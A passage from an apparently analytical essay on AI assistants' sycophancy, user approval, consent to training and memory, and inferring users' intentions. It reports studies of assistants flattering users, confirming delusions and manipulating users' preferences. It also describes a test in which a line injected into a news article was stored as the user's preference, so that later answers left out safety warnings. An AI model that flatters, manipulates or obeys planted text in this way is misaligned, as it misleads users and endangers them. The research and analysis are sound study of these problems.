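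OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Approval in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations with Claude put users at risk of what they call situational disempowerment, meaning false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, or actions that don't fit the user's values. Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each.

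Claude Opus 4.5 rated three kinds of distortion potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users leave moral judgements to the assistant, such as by repeatedly asking whether they are good people. Action distortion potential arises when users let the assistant make decisions that involve their values, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

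Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The other two risks were rarer at that severity. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the assistant.

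The assistant caused these problems more often by agreeing with something the user already suspected than by making things up, which was seldom the cause. The user then built on the assistant's agreement.

The exact percentages depend on an imperfect classifier. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

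The above-average approval of risky conversations mentioned earlier comes from a sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations. It held for moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds, and for conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But the share of thumbs-ups was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values. Users who regret following advice can rate it down, but they have no reason to do so if they still believe something false they were told. As the experiments with hindsight feedback also suggest, approval is a better guide once people can see what went wrong.

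Users choose whether to rate conversations, and those who do may differ from those who don't, which is a good reason not to conclude that users in general prefer such conversations. This matters less for predicting what training on thumbs ratings would reward, because the training data would come from the same self-selected people. Nobody knows, also, how those users would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. People discussing a breakup may give more thumbs-ups whatever the assistant says, although the pattern was similar across topics.

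Users may also be right to value what the classifier flags. Suppose a man with severe dyslexia has his assistant write every message to his landlord and sends them unchanged. The classifier may flag the messages if they involve decisions that matter to him, yet they could express what he wants better than anything he would have written alone. Or a woman asks whether it is normal for her husband to confiscate her phone, and the assistant firmly says no. She asked for a moral judgement and may have badly needed one. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't always disempowering. The higher ratings are therefore a reason for concern about the flagged conversations as a group, but they don't show that any particular thumbs-up was a mistake.

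The researchers also tested a preference model (a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering replies and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This result is less worrying than the thumbs ratings would suggest. It also fits Williams and colleagues' point that an assistant usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

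### Randomised studies of sycophantic replies

Experiments that randomly assign people to an assistant avoid the problem of self-selected raters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship afterward than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic model's replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

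Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant in 12 sessions. People with the sycophantic assistant reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with others. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

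In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. It first tested whether each version would stick to a correct answer when a simulated user pushed back.

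| Version | Agreed with users' stated views | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others use one to improve emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so modest differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

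The largest of these experiments gives some reason for optimism. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an assistant before deciding. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet chatting with it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected the groups to move further apart.

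Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned enough from the assistant to outweigh its bias. On tasks with a correct answer, the assistant made them slightly more accurate. A more sycophantic version narrowed the gap between the groups less, but didn't leave them further apart than having no chat did. On tasks that depend on taste, though, moving away from a first leaning isn't always an improvement.

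People also found this extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with the choices of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, but the two studies made different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second AI step to strip validating language from their neutral assistant, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann made an already agreeable assistant more so. Naveed and Fain found that people disliked the objective version but didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. Together, the results suggest that people miss ordinary agreeableness when it is removed but gain little from more of it. If so, training on approval might not keep making visible flattery more extreme. That limit wouldn't apply to lies that users can't detect, such as the false claim about the flight.

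### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some AI manipulation. A system falls under the main ban if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or its effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
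4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

The second condition requires only an effect, so the ban can cover a distortion that nobody planned. The word "purposefully" in the first condition is harder to apply to an assistant that learned to manipulate from thumbs ratings, though the behavioural account of intent would help. The false claim about the flight would probably satisfy the first four conditions if the user didn't book another flight, but a missed weekend trip may not count as significant harm.

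A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, included vulnerabilities due to known or predicted personality traits. The final Act lists only age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. An assistant that singled out gullible users, as the therapy chatbot did, might therefore fall outside this ban, though the first could still apply.

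Franklin and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act should protect preferences as well as behaviour. A system that learns someone's preferences changes how it treats her, which affects what she does and, in turn, what she prefers. It might distort a preference now and affect her behaviour only much later, when the cause is hard to trace. They propose a ban on systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences.

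The Act already covers later behaviour, since it sets no time limit between the technique and the decision, but someone would have to prove that one led to the other. In the case of the woman whose assistant soothed her worries, no single message caused her to order the burger, and one burger does little harm. A ban that covered preferences could apply before she ordered anything.

Such a ban would also need a way to tell distortion from ordinary change. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as almost any mental process that makes someone like or dislike something, so a good cookery lesson changes preferences too. The ban could exclude the lesson by requiring a manipulative technique, but a court would then have to decide which of the four accounts of manipulation to use. If the court defined manipulation as hidden influence, the ban wouldn't cover an assistant that made a lonely man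 feel guilty whenever he logged off, provided he knew what it was doing.

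## What users consent to

A lonely man may keep using an assistant that he knows makes him feel guilty for logging off. That doesn't mean he has agreed to being treated this way, just as knowing that his neighbour plays the drums at midnight doesn't mean he has given the neighbour permission.

Consent is an act by which one person allows another to do something that would otherwise wrong her. For example, a patient's agreement to an operation makes the surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. Bioethics and data-protection law both have detailed rules for when consent is valid. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979 to guide research on human subjects, requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of what a person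 wants.

| Condition | In medicine and research | In the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The patient understands the procedure, its risks and the alternatives | The person knows at least who will use her data and for what |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces her or puts undue pressure on her | She can refuse without losing out, and a service that doesn't need the data shouldn't depend on her agreeing |
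| Capacity | She can understand and weigh the facts that bear on this decision | For online services, a parent has to agree for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16 |
| A definite object | She agrees to a particular operation or study | She agrees to particular purposes, separately where they differ |
| Withdrawal | She can change her mind, or leave a study without penalty | She can withdraw at any time, as easily as she agreed, though earlier use stays lawful |

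Consent under the GDPR also requires a clear affirmative act, which rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. But a company doesn't always need consent. It can rely on other grounds, such as its own "legitimate interests", and then has to let people object. A setting that is on by default may therefore be lawful even if nobody has consented to it.

### Preferences, habits and defaults

People can prefer something without consenting to it. For example, a man might want his sister to have flowers but not have told his assistant to buy any. People can also consent to something they don't prefer, as when a woman lets a hospital use her blood sample for research but doesn't care whether it does.

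Continued use comes closer to consent, because it is at least something a person does. Someone who sits down in a barber's chair has agreed to a haircut without saying so, since he knows what sitting there means and could easily have stayed away. But a woman who keeps using an assistant after the company emails her new terms may not have read the email. If two years of her notes are in the app, leaving would also be hard.

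Silence can be consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have agreed to Tuesday because they heard the question, knew he would take silence as a yes, and could easily have objected. A user who leaves a default setting alone may have agreed in the same way if she saw the setting, knew what it did and could easily have changed it. If she never opened the menu, she has not agreed in this way, just as a board member who was out of the room would not have.

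A user's answer also covers only what she was asked about. She might consent to the developer training on her conversations, to the assistant remembering her and drawing conclusions about her, or to the assistant changing what she thinks and wants. One user may gladly let the developer train on her chats, where they are mixed with millions of others, but not want the assistant to bring up her divorce a month later. Another may want the assistant to remember everything but not want the developer to learn anything from her conversations.

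### Training on conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that the setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they opt in.

The switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". In *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King says this kind of wording obscures what the companies are doing by appealing to people's sense of social good, and that it implies anyone who declines will make the product worse.

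Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people with personal Claude accounts until 8 October 2025 to accept new terms and decide whether the company could train on their chats. After that date they had to choose before they could go on using Claude. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

People who have to choose have at least seen the question, and these users could refuse and keep the product, which is closer to consent than a default in a menu. However, Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classifies the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the data unless the user disables the setting. If the switch is already on when the question appears, a user who clicks through to get back to work has only left a default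 unchanged, as with a setting in a menu.

Gemini users who kept their chats out of training used to lose their chat history too, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Google separated the two choices in November 2026, as it announced in *We're updating controls in the Gemini app*. The separation fits the GDPR's requirement of separate consent for separate purposes, although training is still on by default for adults. Google also now keeps chats for about two months when history is off, up from 72 hours.

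US users of Meta's assistant can't opt out of training, and since December 2025 Meta has used their chats to target advertising. People in the EU and the UK can object to training through a form. The GDPR lets people object when a company relies on its legitimate interests, so the form doesn't show that anyone consented.

A user who has opted out of training can still make a conversation available for it by accident. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones* (2026) reports that if a ChatGPT user rates a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even with the training setting off. Suppose a woman describes her symptoms over twenty messages and gives a thumbs-down to one reply because it got a dosage wrong. She wanted to report the error, but her click also lets OpenAI train on all twenty messages, and she hasn't consented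 to that unless she knows the rule.

Withdrawing consent has limits too. When a ChatGPT user opts out, OpenAI stops training on new conversations. Anthropic also leaves stored chats out of future training runs, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, but doesn't undo training that has already started or finished. Whatever the user chooses, Anthropic may still use chats flagged by its safety systems to improve its detection of harmful content. Users need to know before they agree that they can't remove their chats from a trained model.

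### Being remembered and modelled

Memory usually has its own setting. OpenAI, for example, has separate settings for personalisation and model improvement. When Google added memory of past chats to Gemini in August 2025, it turned it on by default, initially only in some countries, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini update adds private Temporary Chats and smarter personalization*.

To agree to this, users have to know roughly what the assistant remembers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students or recent graduates, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as one conversation. Some believed their chats went into the model's training data, and others thought the model summarised what they said and stored the important points. Many admitted they didn't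 know, and one wasn't sure whether a memory function existed. A sample this small can't show how common each belief is, but someone who thinks the memory ends with the conversation hasn't agreed to an assistant that remembers her for years. The participants wanted the assistant to ask for explicit consent when it creates a memory.

Asking for consent is harder when the assistant infers things the user never stated. A language model can infer things about a woman's health, her job and her relationship with her manager from her request for help with a sick-leave email. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that made such inferences from people's ChatGPT histories. They showed the results to 18 regular users, who rated 215 inferences.

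On average, participants were comfortable with the inferences, at about 4 on a five-point scale, and more curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. Surprise matters for consent because people can't have agreed to an inference they didn't know anyone could make. Of the 166 inferences that participants judged accurate, they thought 23 weren't useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

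Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inferences. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them, and 2.34 when outside tools used them to act on the person's behalf. One participant felt they had "consented and signed away that violation" by choosing to let ChatGPT help with emails. Even if that is right, agreeing to get help with emails doesn't mean consenting to an advertiser's use of the inferences.

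A developer might try to predict what each user would permit instead of asking. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether nine language models could predict the answers that 1,000 people had given in earlier studies to questions about sharing data with chatbots and AI agents. The models received facts such as each person's age, experience with AI and general attitude to privacy. The best model predicted 40.4% of answers correctly, compared with 20% to 25% for random guessing on most of the questions. A person's stated attitude to privacy was often not the most useful fact. An assistant with months of someone's history might do better, and the test counted a prediction of "often" as wrong when the person had answered "usually". Still, a system that is wrong this often shouldn't act on its guesses about permission, and correctly guessing that a person would give permission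 doesn't mean they have given it.

People who have agreed to let an assistant remember them may not want it to use those memories in every answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied memories and past questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, then compared answers that used the memories with answers that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. When the researchers told the model to bring in personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study used only questions where memory made a big difference to the answer, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

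Ten of these people judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer 68% of the time. This is close to the retest Wu left to future work, and it suggests that many of these judgements are unstable. A single choice between two answers is therefore a poor basis for a lasting rule about how an assistant may use someone's memories.

### How far a standing instruction reaches

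Suppose a user planning a dinner tells her assistant to "keep it brief," and the assistant saves the instruction. A month later, during a power outage, she asks where to put her generator to keep it out of the rain. She has an attached garage, and a very short answer might not warn her about carbon monoxide.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions. For each decision, it listed two or three critical items, meaning information that would protect the user or change what she decides. It then varied only what the assistant remembered about her. In one condition the memory held just the facts of the situation, and in another it also held the line "Prefers short, simple answers".

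| Model | Answers missing a critical item, facts only | The same, with the saved preference | Value choices made for the user, with the saved preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The last column shows how often the model picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 20 decisions that depend on what the user cares about, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Without the saved preference, this happened at most 3% of the time.

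The models' answers could also change without the user stating a preference or consenting to the change. In another condition, she mentioned in an unrelated chat that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of the five then left critical items out of later answers more often. Having any earlier chat accounted for part of that increase. In a further test, she asked for a summary of a news article into which Cahyono had inserted one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the line every time as her own wish for very short answers without warnings. Afterward, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical item. In reply to the generator question, Gemini wrote only "Under an eave or awning."

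A language model wrote the scenarios, and two others judged the answers. The judges agreed on 82% of the critical items, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it missing. Cahyono himself was the only person who reviewed the scenarios, and no real users took part, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The comparison within each model is still convincing, because only the memory changed.

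The user asked for brevity to save time. It is a stretch to say she also agreed to lose a warning that might save her life, especially as a short answer could have included it. With the same preference stored, Gemini once fitted the warning about distance into a 23-word answer. If the assistant silently leaves the warning out, she has no reason to withdraw the instruction, because she doesn't know it is doing harm.

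Some users want fewer warnings. An electrician who has read the same caution about live wires many times can reasonably tell his assistant to drop it. Because he specifies what to leave out, he authorises the omission in a way that he wouldn't by saying "keep it brief".

Cahyono tested two remedies on models that remembered a user as anxious and preferring short answers, and she also asked them to keep it simple. The first remedy told the models never to omit critical information and to mention any details they left out. Only 2% to 8% of answers then left something out without saying so, but the information itself was often still missing, and Gemini's share of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58%. The second remedy had the model list what the user needed to know, without seeing her profile, and then shorten the answer. This restored more of the missing information in four of the five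 models. It treats brevity as a preference about how the assistant phrases its answer, which is probably what she meant.

### Approval that the system produced

The training and memory settings described above don't ask whether the assistant may change what a user thinks or wants. A developer could answer that people are happy with how they have changed. The woman with health problems, whose assistant soothed her worries until she enjoyed burgers without guilt, would say so herself. The case against relying on her approval runs as follows:

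1. The assistant's influence gave her new standards for judging what is good for her.
2. By those standards, she approves of the influence.
3. She would have approved whether or not the influence was good for her, because the new standards would have led her to approve either way.
4. Approval that someone would give either way is no evidence that the influence was good.
5. Her approval therefore can't validate the influence.

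The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which holds in some cases but not in others. Suppose we initially think a change is equally likely to be good or bad for her. If she would approve of 95% of changes of either kind, her approval isn't evidence either way, and the probability that the change was good stays at 50%. If she would approve of 95% of good changes but only 40% of bad ones, her approval raises that probability to about 70%. The customers who re-rated a shopping chatbot after learning what their television could do were in a better position to judge than she is, because the chatbot hadn't changed what they wanted.

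Sincere, reasonable approval of an outcome can still be weak evidence that it was better than the alternatives. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) that people can reasonably be glad of the life they have, even if another would have been better, because they have grown attached to what is in it.

The argument doesn't show that the change was bad or that her January standards are authoritative, since something shaped those standards too. An assistant that permanently held her to them would risk keeping her from changing, like a system that keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist because he was one when it first learned his preferences.

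Approval given after an action is also not permission for it. The man whose assistant bought flowers for his sister can say afterwards that he is glad, and the purchase then stands, but the assistant still risked his money without permission. His later approval does carry some weight, because the purchase didn't change his view of whether assistants should spend his money.

### Agreeing to a change in advance

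A developer could avoid the circle by asking before the influence begins, while the user still has her old standards, but she may not be able to know enough to agree. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices whose value a person can't know beforehand. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like for her until she has one, and having one may change what she cares about. Paul also gives the example of becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it's wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. But they are vampires now, so their enthusiasm is open to the same objection as the approval of the woman with the burger.

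Suppose a woman who lives alone is wondering whether to talk to an AI companion every evening for a year. If Paul is right, she can't work out how much she would value it, so she can't compare that with how much she values her present life.

People can consent to something without knowing how they will experience it. An adult who has been deaf from birth can't know what hearing will be like, yet surgeons accept her consent to a cochlear implant if she understands the operation, its risks, and the possibility that she won't like the result. Paul herself suggests that people can make such choices to discover who they will become. A developer could therefore ask for consent to a transformative product if it told people how others had changed. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking models by Kirk and colleagues produced figures of this kind. Saying in the terms that the product "may affect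 your views" wouldn't be enough, because that doesn't specify what users are consenting to.

Withdrawing consent remains a problem. Unlike an implant, a companion might make its user miserable and also make her want to keep it. The woman could agree at the start to take a two-week break after the first two months and decide during the break whether to continue. This wouldn't restore her old standards, but she would at least be deciding while the companion wasn't talking to her.

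### Judging how the change came about

A user may accept some ways of being changed, such as by evidence, but not others, such as by soothing. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence violates autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

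A user's preferences about how she changes help answer the circularity argument if she formed them before the assistant began to influence her. But the assistant can change these preferences too. After it has soothed her for months, she may no longer mind that it does, so asking her then whether she accepts the method would be circular because the soothing may have shaped her answer. Using an answer she gave before the soothing began avoids this problem, but risks holding her to a view she has since had good reason to give up.

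It may be better to examine the process itself. Suppose the assistant's records show that it reassured her just as warmly in months when her blood tests got worse as in months when they improved. Then she would have relaxed whatever the state of her health, so the third premise is true and her approval provides no evidence. If it reassured her only when the tests improved, her new attitude depended on facts the assistant didn't control. If she had been getting worse, she would still be worried and would presumably not approve, so the third premise is false and her approval provides some evidence.

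This is the strongest reply because someone other than the woman can do the checking. It still requires standards, though. She might object that she cares more about enjoying her food than about her blood tests, and whoever checks the records has to decide whether to accept that. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people generally manage to help others acceptably without a unifying theory of how to help someone who is changing.

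A sound process for changing a user's mind doesn't establish consent either. A man who asks for a beef stew recipe hasn't asked for a carefully argued case against eating meat. Consent hardly matters for small corrections, so an assistant needs no special permission to tell a woman that her neighbour is wrong about her tablets. It matters more when the assistant sets out to change something important about a user over months, even if its arguments are good.

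### Commitments that bind a later self

In January, the woman with health problems told her assistant to refuse what she would ask for later. Ulysses gave his crew a similar order. He had them tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. His order is easy to respect because he foresaw exactly what he would ask for and why, and the danger would soon pass.

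Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains a harder case than that of Ulysses and the Sirens. A young Russian who will inherit large estates wants to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Unlike Ulysses, he is not bewitched, and he may have changed his mind after years of thought.

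A commitment of this kind gives up the right to withdraw, which is a condition of valid consent. Medicine allows this mainly when the later person lacks the capacity to decide. Some psychiatric patients, for example, use written directives to ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. This justification doesn't apply to a woman who wants a burger or a man who wants to make dumplings with his daughter, because both have full capacity.

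But an assistant that won't order a burger does far less to her than a doctor who forces treatment on a patient, because she can still phone the restaurant. The assistant is more like a friend who has promised not to give her cigarettes, and that promise can bind the friend even when she is fully competent. It would be different if the assistant controlled her only bank card, or hid restaurants from her when she searched for them herself.

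The man who planned to work every evening until April could therefore authorise his assistant in January to refuse him in February. But he didn't foresee the evening with his daughter, and refusing him the recipe would follow his instructions but defeat their purpose. If the assistant may decide when that purpose calls for an exception, the commitment is only as reliable as the assistant's judgement, and he may be able to persuade it to give in.

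He could settle this in January by specifying that the refusals end in April, that he gets two exceptions a week without giving a reason, and that cancelling the whole arrangement takes effect the next morning. The dumplings would then use up one exception, and football every night would exceed the limit. Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, GAMSTOP, is stricter. People exclude themselves for six months, a year or five years, and can't reverse this before the period ends.

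An overnight delay would help the woman if she wanted burgers only when she was hungry. It wouldn't help after months of soothing, because she would ask again in the morning just as calmly. Ulysses could rely on his crew to keep him tied to the mast because the temptation came from the Sirens, not the crew.

Her January instruction also had no end date and no provision for cancelling it, and it can't reasonably bind a competent adult for ever. When she cancels it, the assistant should remind her why she gave it, tell her what her latest blood tests showed, and order the burger if she still wants it. Her request authorises that order but not the months of soothing that came before it, and the developer shouldn't use her contentment as a reward for training the next version.

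## Learning intentions, reasons and values instead of preferences

If a user's contentment is a poor guide to whether an assistant has served her well, a developer could instead try to learn what she is trying to do, why, or what she cares about. Researchers often treat these as the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and reports that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

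### Five possible targets

Suppose a woman who works in a care home types: "Write my resignation letter. Last day Friday. Two sentences." Her contract requires four weeks' notice. She has already asked for two such letters this year and sent neither. Staff who haven't given notice by the end of the month will get a $2,000 bonus. She has no savings and no other job, and she believes that nobody should leave residents without a proper handover.

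*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as things an AI system could follow, and divides preferences into two kinds. The system would respond differently depending on which of these it followed.

| Target | The assistant does | With this request, it might |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | what she tells it to do | write two sentences that give Friday as her last day |
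| Intention | what she means it to do | use the earliest date her contract allows, because she means to leave without a dispute |
| Revealed preference | what her behaviour shows she prefers | take the two unsent letters as a sign that she would rather stay |
| Informed preference | what she would want if she were rational and informed | suggest waiting until the bonus is safe |
| Interest | what is objectively best for her | urge her to find another job first |
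| Value | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | add an offer to hand over her residents |

Gabriel finds a problem with each target. Following instructions literally can give people results they didn't want, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. People may reveal a preference for something only because they have adapted to having little, so she may have left the letters unsent because she has grown used to a bad job. To work out her informed preferences, someone has to decide how to correct her actual ones. Stealing might be in her interest, but that wouldn't entitle her to do it. And if the assistant follows values, someone has to choose whose. Gabriel still favours principles based on values, because they can leave room for a person's own direction within limits.

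Carroll and colleagues point out that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour, provided that the reward may depend on the history as well as the present situation. There is therefore no mathematical reason to prefer one of these targets over another. The developer chooses a target when she decides what data to collect and how to interpret it.

### Intentions as partial plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. The care worker may want both to leave and to stay, and weigh the two for months. Once she intends to leave in June, she has settled the question and won't normally reopen it unless something important changes.

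Her intention guides her later reasoning by giving her new problems to solve, such as how to tell her manager, and by ruling out some options, such as signing up for a training course at the home in September. It is also only a partial plan, because she can decide to leave in June without knowing what the letter will say. An assistant can help her fill in the plan, but if it reaches a choice that the plan doesn't cover, it has to ask her or rely on something else.

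Someone can form an intention without having a preference. The woman who couldn't rank her two job offers can still decide to take the one near her parents, and an assistant can help her find a flat there. If the assistant had to represent her decision as a reward, it would give that job a higher number and so record a ranking she never made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that alignment researchers tend to turn goals and intentions into reward functions, although computer scientists have long had ways to represent goals as logical conditions and intentions as partial plans.

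### Inferring a plan from words and actions

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) contrasts inverse reinforcement learning with inverse planning, which treats behaviour as the output of a planner with limited rationality and works backwards to the intention. In the version that *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out, a person is more likely to take an action if it begins a cheap plan for reaching her goal, given what she believes:

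P(action | goal, beliefs) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the best plan that starts with the action)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal. With her beliefs held fixed, this is:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Suppose the care worker hasn't mentioned resigning, and her assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that she plans to resign and an 80% chance that she plans to ask for a raise. She can open either the page on notice periods or the salary table. If she plans to resign, her best plan takes two steps if she starts with the notice page and four if she starts with the salary table. If she wants a raise, it takes five steps starting with the notice page and three starting with the salary table. With β = 1, she would open the notice page first 88% of the time if she plans to resign and 12% of the time if she wants a raise. If she opens it, the assistant's probability that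 she plans to resign rises from 20% to 65%.

She then writes, "Help me with a letter to my manager." If people who are resigning say this three times as often as people who want a raise, the probability that she is resigning rises to 85%. The assistant can now predict steps she hasn't taken yet, such as choosing a last day. A method that fitted a lasting reward to her clicks might instead learn that she likes pages about notice periods and offer her more of them next week, even though her plan ends when she sends the letter.

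Inverse planning can also infer intentions from failed actions. If an employee opens an old handbook because she wrongly believes it contains the rules for giving notice, opening it is still evidence that she is resigning.

The difference between the two methods isn't absolute, because a goal can be written as a reward given only on completion. The first formula is also the noisily rational model with costs in place of utilities, so it has the same limits. The inferred goal also depends on which goals are listed. If the care worker were looking up notice periods for a colleague and writing to her manager about a broken hoist, the assistant would still be 85% sure that she was resigning.

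Newer systems use language models to avoid a fixed list of possible goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that does this. A person says she wants "a quick Italian dinner" and boils water, so the robot judges pasta more likely than rice and fetches some. When she adds it to the pot, pasta becomes more likely still, but several dishes remain possible, so the robot asks whether she wants red or white sauce. She says red, and it brings a tomato.

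The robot asks only when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting her. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each goal. With n possible goals, it asks when

H > C × ln n

The cost of interrupting, C, is highest just after the robot asks a question and then falls to a minimum. If four dishes are equally likely, H equals ln 4, so the robot asks whenever C is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, it asks only when C is below about 0.42. Ghose and colleagues report that their robot made significantly fewer mistakes than systems that relied on words alone or actions alone. They tested it in simulated cooking tasks and a real-world proof of concept.

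Other systems use language models for different parts of the calculation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to estimate how likely each action would be, given a goal and a belief. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output hypotheses about a user's goals and beliefs, with probabilities, because the full calculation can be too slow when the possibilities are unlimited. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* comes closest to Bratman's account because it represents an intention as a program with ordered subgoals.

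### Evaluate, weigh, decide

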